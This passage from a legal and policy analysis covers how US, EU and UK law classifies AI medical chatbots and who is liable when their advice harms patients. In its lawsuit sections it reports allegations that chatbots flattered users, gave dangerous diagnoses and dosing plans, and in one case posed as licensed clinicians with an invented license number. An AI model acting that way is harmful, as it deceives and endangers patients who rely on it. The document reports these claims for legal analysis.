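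Critics think the disclaimers hide what companies are selling. The article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, calls ChatGPT Health an unregulated medical chatbot and says that if OpenAI "wants to play doctor, it has to play by the rules". Its main concern is that a chatbot will tell a sick person that nothing is wrong. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health, according to MedTech Dive. Becker observes in *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* that some states are already acting while the FDA holds back.

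A company can plausibly say that its general-purpose chatbot has no medical purpose, because it would sell much the same product if nobody asked medical questions. Regulating the whole chatbot as a medical device would also affect many plainly educational answers, and could leave people with worse sources of health information.

The same disclaimer carries less weight when a company builds a separate health product, asks users for their medical records and has physicians tune its advice on when to seek care. The company knows that people who connect their blood tests to a chatbot want to find out whether something is wrong with them and what they should do, rather than learn about blood tests in general. The FDA could examine those functions separately from the rest of ChatGPT, just as its action against 23andMe stopped the health reports while the ancestry reports stayed on sale.

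## Who is liable when an AI answer causes harm?

The FDA can stop a company from selling an unauthorized device, but it does not compensate people the device injures. To get compensation, a patient usually has to sue under state law, which has its own tests for who was at fault. A company can lose such a lawsuit over software the FDA has never regulated or a device the FDA has cleared.

Whether software counts as a medical device still affects a lawsuit. Some kinds of FDA authorization block certain legal claims. If software is excluded from regulation because a clinician can review the basis of its advice, its developer can argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake.

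A patient cannot sue a company merely for skipping FDA review, because only the government can enforce the federal statute. Some state courts, however, let a jury treat the violation as evidence of negligence. Lawsuits may also help the FDA, because they can force a company to hand over internal documents showing what it knows about how people use its chatbot. Under 21 CFR 801.4, that knowledge can be evidence of intended use.

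### The clinician

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A doctor who followed a software recommendation is in much the same position as one who followed a textbook. The source may help show that the decision was reasonable, but the doctor is still responsible for it.

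Suppose a language model advises the doctor whose patient has pneumonia symptoms, and the patient comes to harm. The general rules of malpractice suggest these outcomes:

| Model's advice | Doctor's choice | Doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The standard antibiotic | Follows it | Strong, even if the drug fails |
| The standard antibiotic | Chooses an unusual drug instead | Weak without a good medical reason, and the advice may be on record |
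| An unusual drug | Follows it | Weak without a reason beyond the model's advice |
| An unusual drug | Gives the standard antibiotic | Usually strong, even if the model was right |

The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen made a similar analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019, pointing out that these rules encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That protects patients from a model's strange mistakes, but they also lose the benefit of its advice when it is better than the doctor's own judgment.

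Jurors may be more forgiving than the table suggests. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it, but rejecting unusual advice gave no similar protection. The participants read a short scenario and heard no expert witnesses, so a real jury could decide differently.

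*AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's analysis of recent lawsuits, warns that clinicians who "rubber stamp" AI assessments without using their own judgment risk a negligence claim. The tool's records could make such a claim easier to prove. For example, a patient's lawyer could use click data to show that the doctor never opened a linked guideline that contradicted the tool's answer.

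Doctors may eventually face the opposite claim, that they were negligent because they did not consult a model. Courts usually let the medical profession set its own standard of care, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her thirties a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. A patient could make the same argument about a cheap and accurate AI check. Doctors could reasonably respond by citing the experiments on wrong AI advice.

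### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, which complicates claims based on their negligence. A patient may also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by choosing an AI tool without checking it or by ignoring reports that the tool was making mistakes.

ArentFox Schiff says institutions that authorize AI tools take on a duty to supervise them. It recommends testing a tool against clinicians before deployment and deciding in advance how poor its results must be for the hospital to withdraw it. These precautions are sensible, but they could also become evidence in a lawsuit. A patient's case is easier to make if the hospital set an error limit and then ignored it.

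The hospital can use its contract with the vendor to decide who pays. ArentFox Schiff advises hospitals to negotiate indemnification, a promise by the vendor to cover losses from errors such as a hallucinated fact or a missed emergency. McGuireWoods advises providers to review their vendor contracts and malpractice insurance, and to define where the software may act alone and where a physician must step in. These contracts do not normally limit what an injured patient can claim, because the patient never signed them.

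### What patients claim against developers

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over medical answers from ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the court filing by his lawyers, GPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. It allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and said his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had eight to ten more. He followed the advice. On 13 July 2025, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him, hours after the chatbot had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". The complaint says his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

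CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. No court has tested the lawsuit's allegations.

The complaint includes the main kinds of claim that a developer can expect:

- **Design defect.** Winters says OpenAI made ChatGPT too humanlike and too eager to please, and gave it a memory that deepened his reliance on it. He also says OpenAI could have made it end conversations during a medical crisis, as it allegedly already did for copyright requests.
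- **Failure to warn.** The product carried the label "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Winters says this did not tell him that it could give dangerous medical advice.
- **Negligence.** He says a reasonably careful company would have tested the model for longer and restricted its medical advice.
- **Misrepresentation.** He says OpenAI promoted its safety features while knowing that they routinely failed. The complaint brings this claim under California's law against unfair competition.

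For the first two claims, Winters relies partly on strict liability, which can make the seller of a defective product pay even if it was careful. California courts use two tests for a design defect. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify the design.

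Negligence depends on how the company behaved given what it knew. ArentFox Schiff notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged unresolved risks of emotional overreliance in the model's safety documentation before Winters fell ill. The firm also mentions OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that a newer model had 71% fewer factual problems in health answers. Winters may have trouble using this to prove negligence, because courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements for that purpose so that companies are not afraid to make them. California's Supreme Court has held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability.

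Causation may be the hardest part of these cases. Winters had been ill since 2022, and the complaint says relatives urged him to see a doctor. OpenAI could argue that he chose to ignore them, while his lawyers say the chatbot persuaded him to. The saved conversations will help a jury follow what happened, but they cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

Other people have made similar claims:

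- The family of Sam Nelson, a California student who died of an overdose, says ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).
- David Rosenthal of Washington state says it helped him choose medications and gave him doses before he was hospitalized with mental health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).
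- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say it designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The epilepsy case is close to the FDA's main concern, because a tapering schedule for one patient is about as specific as a treatment output can be.

### Is an answer a product?

Strict liability normally applies only to products. The precedent that most helps developers is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product for purposes of strict liability and that a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts.

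The same court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also remarked that software might be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". A chatbot that tells a patient which pill to take has something in common with both the book and the chart. It explains things in prose, like the book, but it also works out an answer for one person's situation. Unlike Putnam, which distributed a book others wrote, a chatbot's developer builds the system that writes the text.

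The best-known chatbot ruling came from Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

Lawyers have read the order differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the court rejected the categorical argument that software cannot be a product, while an article on Mondaq says the question remained open. Both readings are defensible, because Conway ruled only on whether the claims could proceed. The parties then settled, with no admission of liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026), and the judge dismissed the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character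 Technologies*, 2026). The order is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts can follow or ignore.

Conway's distinction would be awkward to apply to a medical answer. If a patient complains that a dose was wrong, the developer can say that the complaint is about a false statement, like the one about the mushrooms. Winters' lawyers instead attack the chatbot's design, including its memory, its flattery and its lack of an emergency stop. But the flattery would have done him little physical harm if the medical advice had been right. A court will have to decide whether he is suing over the design or over what the chatbot told him.

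Developers still dispute that their chatbots are products. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument has some support because courts have typically viewed software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). If OpenAI won on this point, patients could still sue for negligence, which also covers services.

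John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks strict liability could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm, and that it assumes courts know more than they do about AI's overall effects. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes him calling this "epistemological arrogance". His concern applies well to medical answers. A person whom a chatbot sends to the hospital in time has no reason to sue, so courts see mainly the failures. This supports requiring proof of carelessness more than it supports giving developers immunity.

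A San Francisco court may issue the next important rulings. It coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and ArentFox Schiff says Winters' case has joined them. Most of the original cases concern psychological harm or suicide. Families were still pursuing their cases there in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

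### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. Conway was not persuaded at that stage. Futurism quotes her finding that the defendants failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did not rule that such words can never be speech, and the case settled before she had to decide the question.

According to an article from the think tank AEI, whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output may be the ultimate issue, because that protection would probably defeat most injury claims against developers. This view seems too broad for medical advice. If a doctor tells a patient to take a fatal dose, the patient's family can sue even though the doctor only spoke. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court mentioned malpractice law as an example of permissible regulation of professional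 conduct that only incidentally affects speech. A developer would probably rather compare its chatbot to an author than to a doctor, because the comparison with a doctor implies a doctor's responsibilities.

The other possible defense is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This protects a forum when a member posts a dangerous cure. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which seems to include a company whose model writes an answer.

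A developer could reply that the model only rearranges what other people wrote. This argument is more convincing when a search tool displays a passage from someone else's web page than when it writes a summary. The argument is weakest when the summary contains advice that none of the cited pages gave, like Google's advice about the child with the bumped head.

ArentFox Schiff writes that Conway also rejected a Section 230 defense. This appears to be a mistake. George Mason University's teaching slides on the case (2026) show that Character Technologies based its motion to dismiss on other grounds, the first of which was the First Amendment. How Section 230 applies to generated medical text remains unsettled.

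### What changes when a doctor stands in between?

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to know. If the maker did so, the patient generally has no failure-to-warn claim against it.

The rule suits a product such as UpDoc's, which a clinician must prescribe and configure. It might also help developers of decision support for doctors, though courts would first have to extend it to software that is not a prescription product. If they did, the disclosures that the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, such as which patients the software was not tested on, could also serve as warnings. A developer that puts these limits three clicks away may weaken both its defense and its claim to be unregulated.

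When a patient asks a chatbot directly, no doctor is involved, so the reason for the rule no longer applies. Courts have made exceptions in similar situations. Some required vaccine makers to warn patients directly when mass immunization programs gave shots without a doctor deciding for each patient. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court declined to apply the rule in full to a contraceptive that its maker had advertised to women. The argument for an exception is stronger for a consumer chatbot than in either situation, because the company does not involve a doctor at any stage.

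### Can FDA authorization block a lawsuit?

The federal device statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has held that a jury verdict can count as a state requirement, so the statute sometimes preempts (overrides) a patient's claim. The extent of preemption depends largely on how the device reached the market.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred the patient's claims about its design and labeling. Patients can still sue if the maker violated the FDA's requirements. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) involved a pacemaker marketed through a 510(k) notification. The Court let the patient's claims proceed because the FDA had compared the device with older ones and had not required any particular design. It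 noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k).

| Status of the software | Does it block state-law claims? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Yes, most claims about design and warnings | Decided in *Riegel* |
| De Novo | Perhaps, if a claim conflicts with a specific FDA requirement for that type of device | Unsettled |
| 510(k) clearance | Generally not | Largely decided in *Lohr* |
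| Enforcement discretion | Probably not, because the FDA has reviewed nothing | Inferred from *Lohr* |
| Not a device | No, because the provision covers only devices | Follows from the statute's wording |

A developer that keeps its chatbot outside device law therefore gives up any chance of this defense. The loss is small, since most AI devices would go through 510(k) and get little protection anyway. UpDoc's clearance would probably not stop a patient from suing over a wrong insulin dose. Only premarket approval offers strong protection, and few companies would choose years of clinical trials just to avoid lawsuits over a model they expect to replace within months.

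Preemption also protects only the maker. If a premarket-approved system gave a doctor bad advice, the patient might be unable to sue the company, leaving only the doctor and the hospital as possible defendants.

### How wording could matter in court

Changing "start drug X" to "consider drug X" hardly affects whether software counts as a medical device, but it could matter more in a lawsuit. Juries in these cases have to decide what risks a company should have foreseen and how a reasonable reader would have understood its product, and tone is relevant to both questions.

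An answer's wording could help show that reliance was foreseeable. Winters' complaint alleges that OpenAI could have expected a vulnerable user to rely on GPT-4o because of its "confident, anthropomorphic tone". The crisis hotline experiment gives this argument some support, since clinicians followed an explicit recommendation more often than a flag. But the experiment did not test patients or a long conversation, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the tone influenced that particular user.

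A warning could also be inadequate because of its wording. If the chatbot tells a woman that her chest pain is certainly muscular and she can go back to bed, a general "check important info" label at the bottom of the screen does not make clear that this answer might be wrong. In October 2024 ChatGPT told Winters to consult a health care provider about numbness in his thigh, but according to the complaint, it gave such advice less often as the conversations grew longer. A jury might conclude that OpenAI knew how to give a useful warning and allowed it to disappear.

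Disclaimers can help protect a developer, however. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge dismissed a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. The ruling may not help developers much in medical cases, because a sick person at night is much less able to check an answer than a journalist with time to do so. Still, it shows that a court may give a disclaimer more weight in a lawsuit than the FDA does when it decides whether software is a device.

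Finally, an answer's style might imply expertise. A chatbot that writes "in my clinical experience" encourages the reader to treat it as a doctor. A fluent, confident tone alone is weaker evidence, because encyclopedias are written that way too.

A developer cannot remove these risks by making every answer tentative. ArentFox Schiff cites a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In those scenarios, a more forceful answer would have been safer. The firm therefore recommends both persistent disclosures and reliable referral to emergency help. Telling the man with the tight chest to "go to an emergency department now" is directive, but a developer would much rather defend that answer in court than a balanced list of causes that led him to stay home.

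### State laws on posing as a doctor

States license doctors and therapists, and some have begun to use that authority to regulate AI. California's AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 4999.9 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It applies existing restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice.

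According to ArentFox Schiff, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under the state's medical practice law in May 2026, alleging that the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a license number for a physician assistant. The case is fairly simple because a court can decide whether a false license number is misleading without analyzing the chatbot's tone.

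Winters is asking for a broader reading of section 4999.9. His complaint alleges that one violation occurred when ChatGPT conveyed "the authority and confidence of a medical professional" in assessing his condition. The statute refers to terms, letters and phrases, so a confident manner may not be enough. OpenAI can also object that the section took effect more than five months after his embolism.

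Another of his claims avoids the timing problem because it relies on an older law, Section 2052, which prohibits practicing medicine without a license. He argues in the complaint that ChatGPT did this when it diagnosed him and planned his treatment. If a court agrees, California law would presume that OpenAI was negligent unless the company proved that it had acted with due care. The court would first have to decide that a company can practice medicine through software. If it can, software that the FDA leaves alone could still break state law by giving one person a diagnosis.

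Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks and, with the client's consent, for support such as analyzing session notes. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Disclosing that the service is AI is no defense, because the act restricts the service itself and not just claims about who provides it. The act could also deprive some people of the only support they can afford.

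State attorneys general can also sue AI companies. Eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas sued nine days later under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These suits are not mainly about medicine, but a state can bring a consumer protection case without finding a patient whose injury it can trace to one answer.

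### Should developers or doctors answer for performance?

Doctors and hospitals worry that they will be held liable for mistakes they had no practical way to detect. In comments on the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

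Developers state their position most clearly in court and in their terms of use. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace professionals, which leaves the decision with the user or the doctor. The coalition that petitioned the FDA in 2023 took a similar view of transparent software for clinicians.

The provider groups have the better argument about performance. A doctor can notice that a model overlooked a penicillin allergy, but not that its risk scores are too high. The developer can test for inflated scores and correct them for every hospital at once. The argument is less convincing when the doctor had the missing fact and the time to use it, because making developers pay for those mistakes too would give doctors less reason to check.

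The FDA cannot assign liability as the groups would like, because state courts decide who pays an injured patient. It can require device makers to test their products and disclose the results, which would give patients and doctors evidence to use against a maker that did neither. Those requirements would not apply to a chatbot that falls outside device law, and a doctor who relies on one may be going against its terms of use.

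## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line?

European law has no exclusion for decision support that a clinician can check. In the European Union (EU), a tool that recommends treatments for a particular patient is generally a medical device, even if it lists several options, cites its sources and leaves the decision to a doctor. The EU regulates such tools even when a mistake would be minor, and regulates them more strictly when a mistake could be serious.

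### The EU definition and the *Snitem* case

Article 2 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, predicting or treating disease. The directive that the MDR replaced did not mention prediction or prognosis, so risk scores now fit the definition more clearly.

Under the MDR, the evidence of a product's intended purpose is what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. This is narrower than the US test, which also covers design and the company's knowledge. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot without making medical claims therefore has an even better argument in the EU that its product is not a medical device.

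The leading case began in 2014, when France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France challenged the rule. Unusually for software companies, they wanted their products to count as medical devices, because a device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements, can circulate freely in the EU. France could not demand a further certificate for such a device.

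In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that stand-alone software can be a medical device. It held that software qualifies only if the manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose, so use in a medical setting is not enough. Software has such a purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, in order to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Software that only stores records, or only displays the contraindications from a drug's instructions, does not. This was the court's first decision on the status of stand-alone software, according to Minssen, Mimler and Mak in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*.

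A language model can repeat general drug information and apply it to a particular patient in the same conversation. If a doctor asks when the diabetes drug metformin is unsafe, the model can repeat the drug's instructions. If the doctor then enters a patient's kidney results and asks whether this patient can take it, the model is doing what the court described as a device function. The product's status as a device still depends on whether its maker intends it to answer that kind of question.

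### When does information concern an individual patient?

The main EU guidance on software is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states, first issued it in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law.

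The guidance sets out steps for deciding whether software is a device. Software that only stores, transmits or compresses data, or performs a "simple search", is not a device. Nor is software that does more but does not act for the benefit of individual patients, such as software that provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways. Software that is not excluded by these steps and has a medical purpose is a device. The risk of harm does not affect this decision.

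A tool that summarizes the pneumonia guideline for any reader would therefore stay outside the MDR. It would probably become a device if its maker also intended it to apply the guideline to a patient's age, symptoms and recent antibiotics. The guidance describes decision support software as combining general medical information with patient-specific data to produce recommendations, and classifies it as a device whether or not the user is a professional.

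A May 2025 draft of the revised guidance said that a search using natural language processing is not a "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose. Under that draft, a maker could not avoid regulation just by calling a language model a search engine for medical literature. This limit is sensible because a doctor who describes a patient and receives a treatment plan has done more than look up a document.

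### Rule 11

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For most class I software, the manufacturer can declare that the product meets the requirements. A notified body, which is an independent organization designated by a member state, must assess software in class IIa or higher before sale.

Rule 11 sets the class for most software. Software that its maker intends to inform diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is class IIa or IIb, and all other software is class I. Few products qualify for class I because almost all medical software informs diagnostic or treatment decisions. The guidance's examples of class I software include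 a fertility app and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating.

Rule 11 differs most from US law in the words "provide information". The FDA asks whether software for clinicians gives a recommendation or a directive, but under Rule 11 software can fall into class IIa for providing information that contains neither.

To help manufacturers apply the rule, the guidance combines the patient's condition with the importance of the information:

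| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Not serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

For example, software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is class III, and software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is class IIb.

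The distinction between informing and driving a decision comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, and the FDA's 2019 draft also used it. In the EU, it affects only a device's risk class, so a developer who rewords an instruction as information may face lighter regulation but is still regulated.

### One tool in both systems

Suppose a doctor is treating a woman who has breast cancer and a BRCA mutation. The doctor types the patient's diagnosis, medical history and mutation test result into a tool built on a language model. The tool ranks the suitable chemotherapy drugs, links to the full report of each study it used and shows which studies best match the patient.

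In the United States, this tool can stay unregulated because it closely resembles the FDA's example of cancer software that meets all four criteria.

The EU guidance gives a very similar example, software that ranks all available chemotherapy options for people with BRCA mutations, and puts it in class IIa. The links to the studies don't change the classification, because the MDR has no counterpart to Criterion 4. The developer would need a notified body's assessment and clinical evidence for a tool that it could sell in the United States without FDA review.

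The two systems also respond differently when the developer changes the tool:

| Version of the tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks drugs for this patient, with full study reports | Not a device | Device, class IIa |
| Gives the same ranking without access to the studies | Device | Device, class IIa |
| Names one drug, the only appropriate option | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if the other criteria are met | Device, possibly class IIb or III |
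| Also analyzes the patient's scan | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Summarizes a guideline for no particular patient | Not a device | Not a device |

The EU classes in this table are less certain than the device status. Under the guidance, cancer is a critical condition, and the ranked list is in class IIa only because it "informs" the doctor. But Rule 11 itself refers to the effect of the decision, and a badly chosen chemotherapy drug can kill a patient. A court that followed the rule's wording more closely could put the tool in class III.

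The EU approach is in one respect easier to apply to a language model, because a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a doctor could review an answer, or whether the model was right to leave out the other drugs. The drawback is that a carefully sourced tool for doctors goes through an outside assessment, while a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice may not.

### What does the AI Act add?

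The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the MDR requires an outside body to assess that device. Class IIa software normally needs this assessment. Rule 11 therefore determines both how a tool gets its CE mark and whether the high-risk duties apply to it.

Those duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping logs and designing the system for human oversight. The developer must also make the output clear enough for users to interpret, and enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware of automation bias. Much the same concerns led the FDA to emphasize review by clinicians, but addressing them in the United States can help exempt a tool from regulation, while the EU requires it of tools that are already regulated.

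The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed these duties. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The AI Act also lists certain uses as high-risk in their own right, including triage of emergency patients, and the duties for those start on 2 December 2027. The MDR's requirements already apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the MDR, including Rule 11 and its relationship with the AI Act, so these rules may change again.

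### The British position

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the British rules, says in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* that AI used for a medical purpose is "very likely" to be a device. Since 2023, it has held that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted or promoted for a medical purpose probably is one.

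The British regulations have no Rule 11. Software's class there can depend on whether it "allows direct diagnosis", for example by diagnosing a disease independently or providing decisive information for a diagnosis. The chemotherapy tool would also be a device in Britain, but probably a class I device, because the doctor already knows the diagnosis. Its maker could then put it on the market without an outside assessment.

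The MHRA held a workshop in February 2026 on how these rules fit language models. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a program in which the agency works with developers to test regulation in practice. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of participants from industry, health care, research and the agency itself, and is not MHRA policy.

The participants gave wording more weight than the FDA does. They thought "You have this disease" would probably make a language model a device, whereas "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user and does not suggest medical advice. They also thought a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough, and that a product's status should depend on its actual functions and risks.

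These views are hard to reconcile, because adding "may", like adding a disclaimer, does not change what the software does. The MHRA's account of direct diagnosis also undermines the distinction, because even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct when patients use the product. So "You may have diabetes" could put the software in a higher class, although the participants thought such wording suggested that it was not a device at all.

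In some of the workshop's examples, the context of the advice was more useful than its grammar for classifying it. Walking 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but the participants felt it could be medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug. They also discussed Nu, an AI health coach that the British company Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan wants Nu to explain customers' blood tests. The participants thought this would approach the legal boundary once Nu used a person's results to diagnose, manage or treat a condition. They could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, is a direct diagnosis.

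The participants also noticed that if regulated tools become more cautious and refuse questions outside their validated purpose, people may go to a general-purpose chatbot that answers everything. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but the MHRA would find this hard to enforce under device law against a chatbot with no stated medical purpose.

In June 2026, the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* warned that a language model's behavior can shift significantly without a deliberate design change, and that without suitable guardrails a product may then operate beyond its intended purpose. This suggests that the agency expects developers to control their models' behavior as well as the claims on their labels.

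An independent commission that the MHRA launched in 2025 published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include a staged rollout for new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the agency, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this did not itself change the definition of a device. The industry association ABHI (2026) had argued in February that existing device legislation was still sufficient for AI.

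The MHRA also consulted until April 2026 on recognizing CE-marked devices indefinitely, as Hill Dickinson's *MHRA* explains. If the proposal becomes law, a developer with EU certification could keep selling its tool in Britain without separate British approval. Rule 11 would then influence which tools British doctors use, even though it is not part of British law.

### Can a general-purpose model be certified for medicine?

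A manufacturer seeking certification has to say who will use the device, on which patients and for what purpose. Some scholars doubt that this is possible for a model that answers any question. Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots used in patient care were medical devices but were too unreliable to be approved.

Under the MDR, a manufacturer defines a product's intended use, then identifies the risks, reduces them and monitors the product after sale. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), by the legal scholars Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, argues that even a language model trained on medical data does not fit this sequence, however accurate it is, because each user's prompt can change what it is used for.

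Their example is a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. A doctor uploads an X-ray and asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess instead. If the model answers, it is helping to diagnose other lung diseases, and the manufacturer may not have assessed the risks or the patients for that use. Training the model on medical exam questions does not solve this, because a good score does not establish who should use the tool or in what circumstances.

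Onitiu and her co-authors do not rule out certification. They propose that manufacturers define a model's intended use by working backward from the tasks people might give it, the hazards that training creates and the errors that could affect many patients.

This should reveal uses that a narrow label would leave out, but it risks widening the official purpose to include whatever the model does. In the lung cancer example, the manufacturer could instead make the tool refuse questions about abscesses and test whether it does so reliably.

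A narrower product can already be certified. In 2025 a German tool called Prof. Valmed received a CE mark in class IIb. It uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from a curated collection of medical documents. The certificate covers a product with a defined purpose and set of users, not every medical question the underlying model could answer, so it does not refute the doubts about certifying a general-purpose model.

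## Should the line be drawn differently for generative AI?

Congress wrote the exclusion for clinicians' decision support in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. Some people want to exempt more software. Others would regulate software according to the harm it could cause, test language models roughly the way doctors are tested, or apply device law to general-purpose chatbots. The government could combine these ideas, for example by exempting more tools for doctors while still regulating chatbots for patients.

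### Exempting more tools for clinicians

The argument for a wider exemption is that doctors are trained to judge the software's advice and remain responsible for the decision, and that if they can reject bad suggestions, FDA review mainly delays good ones.

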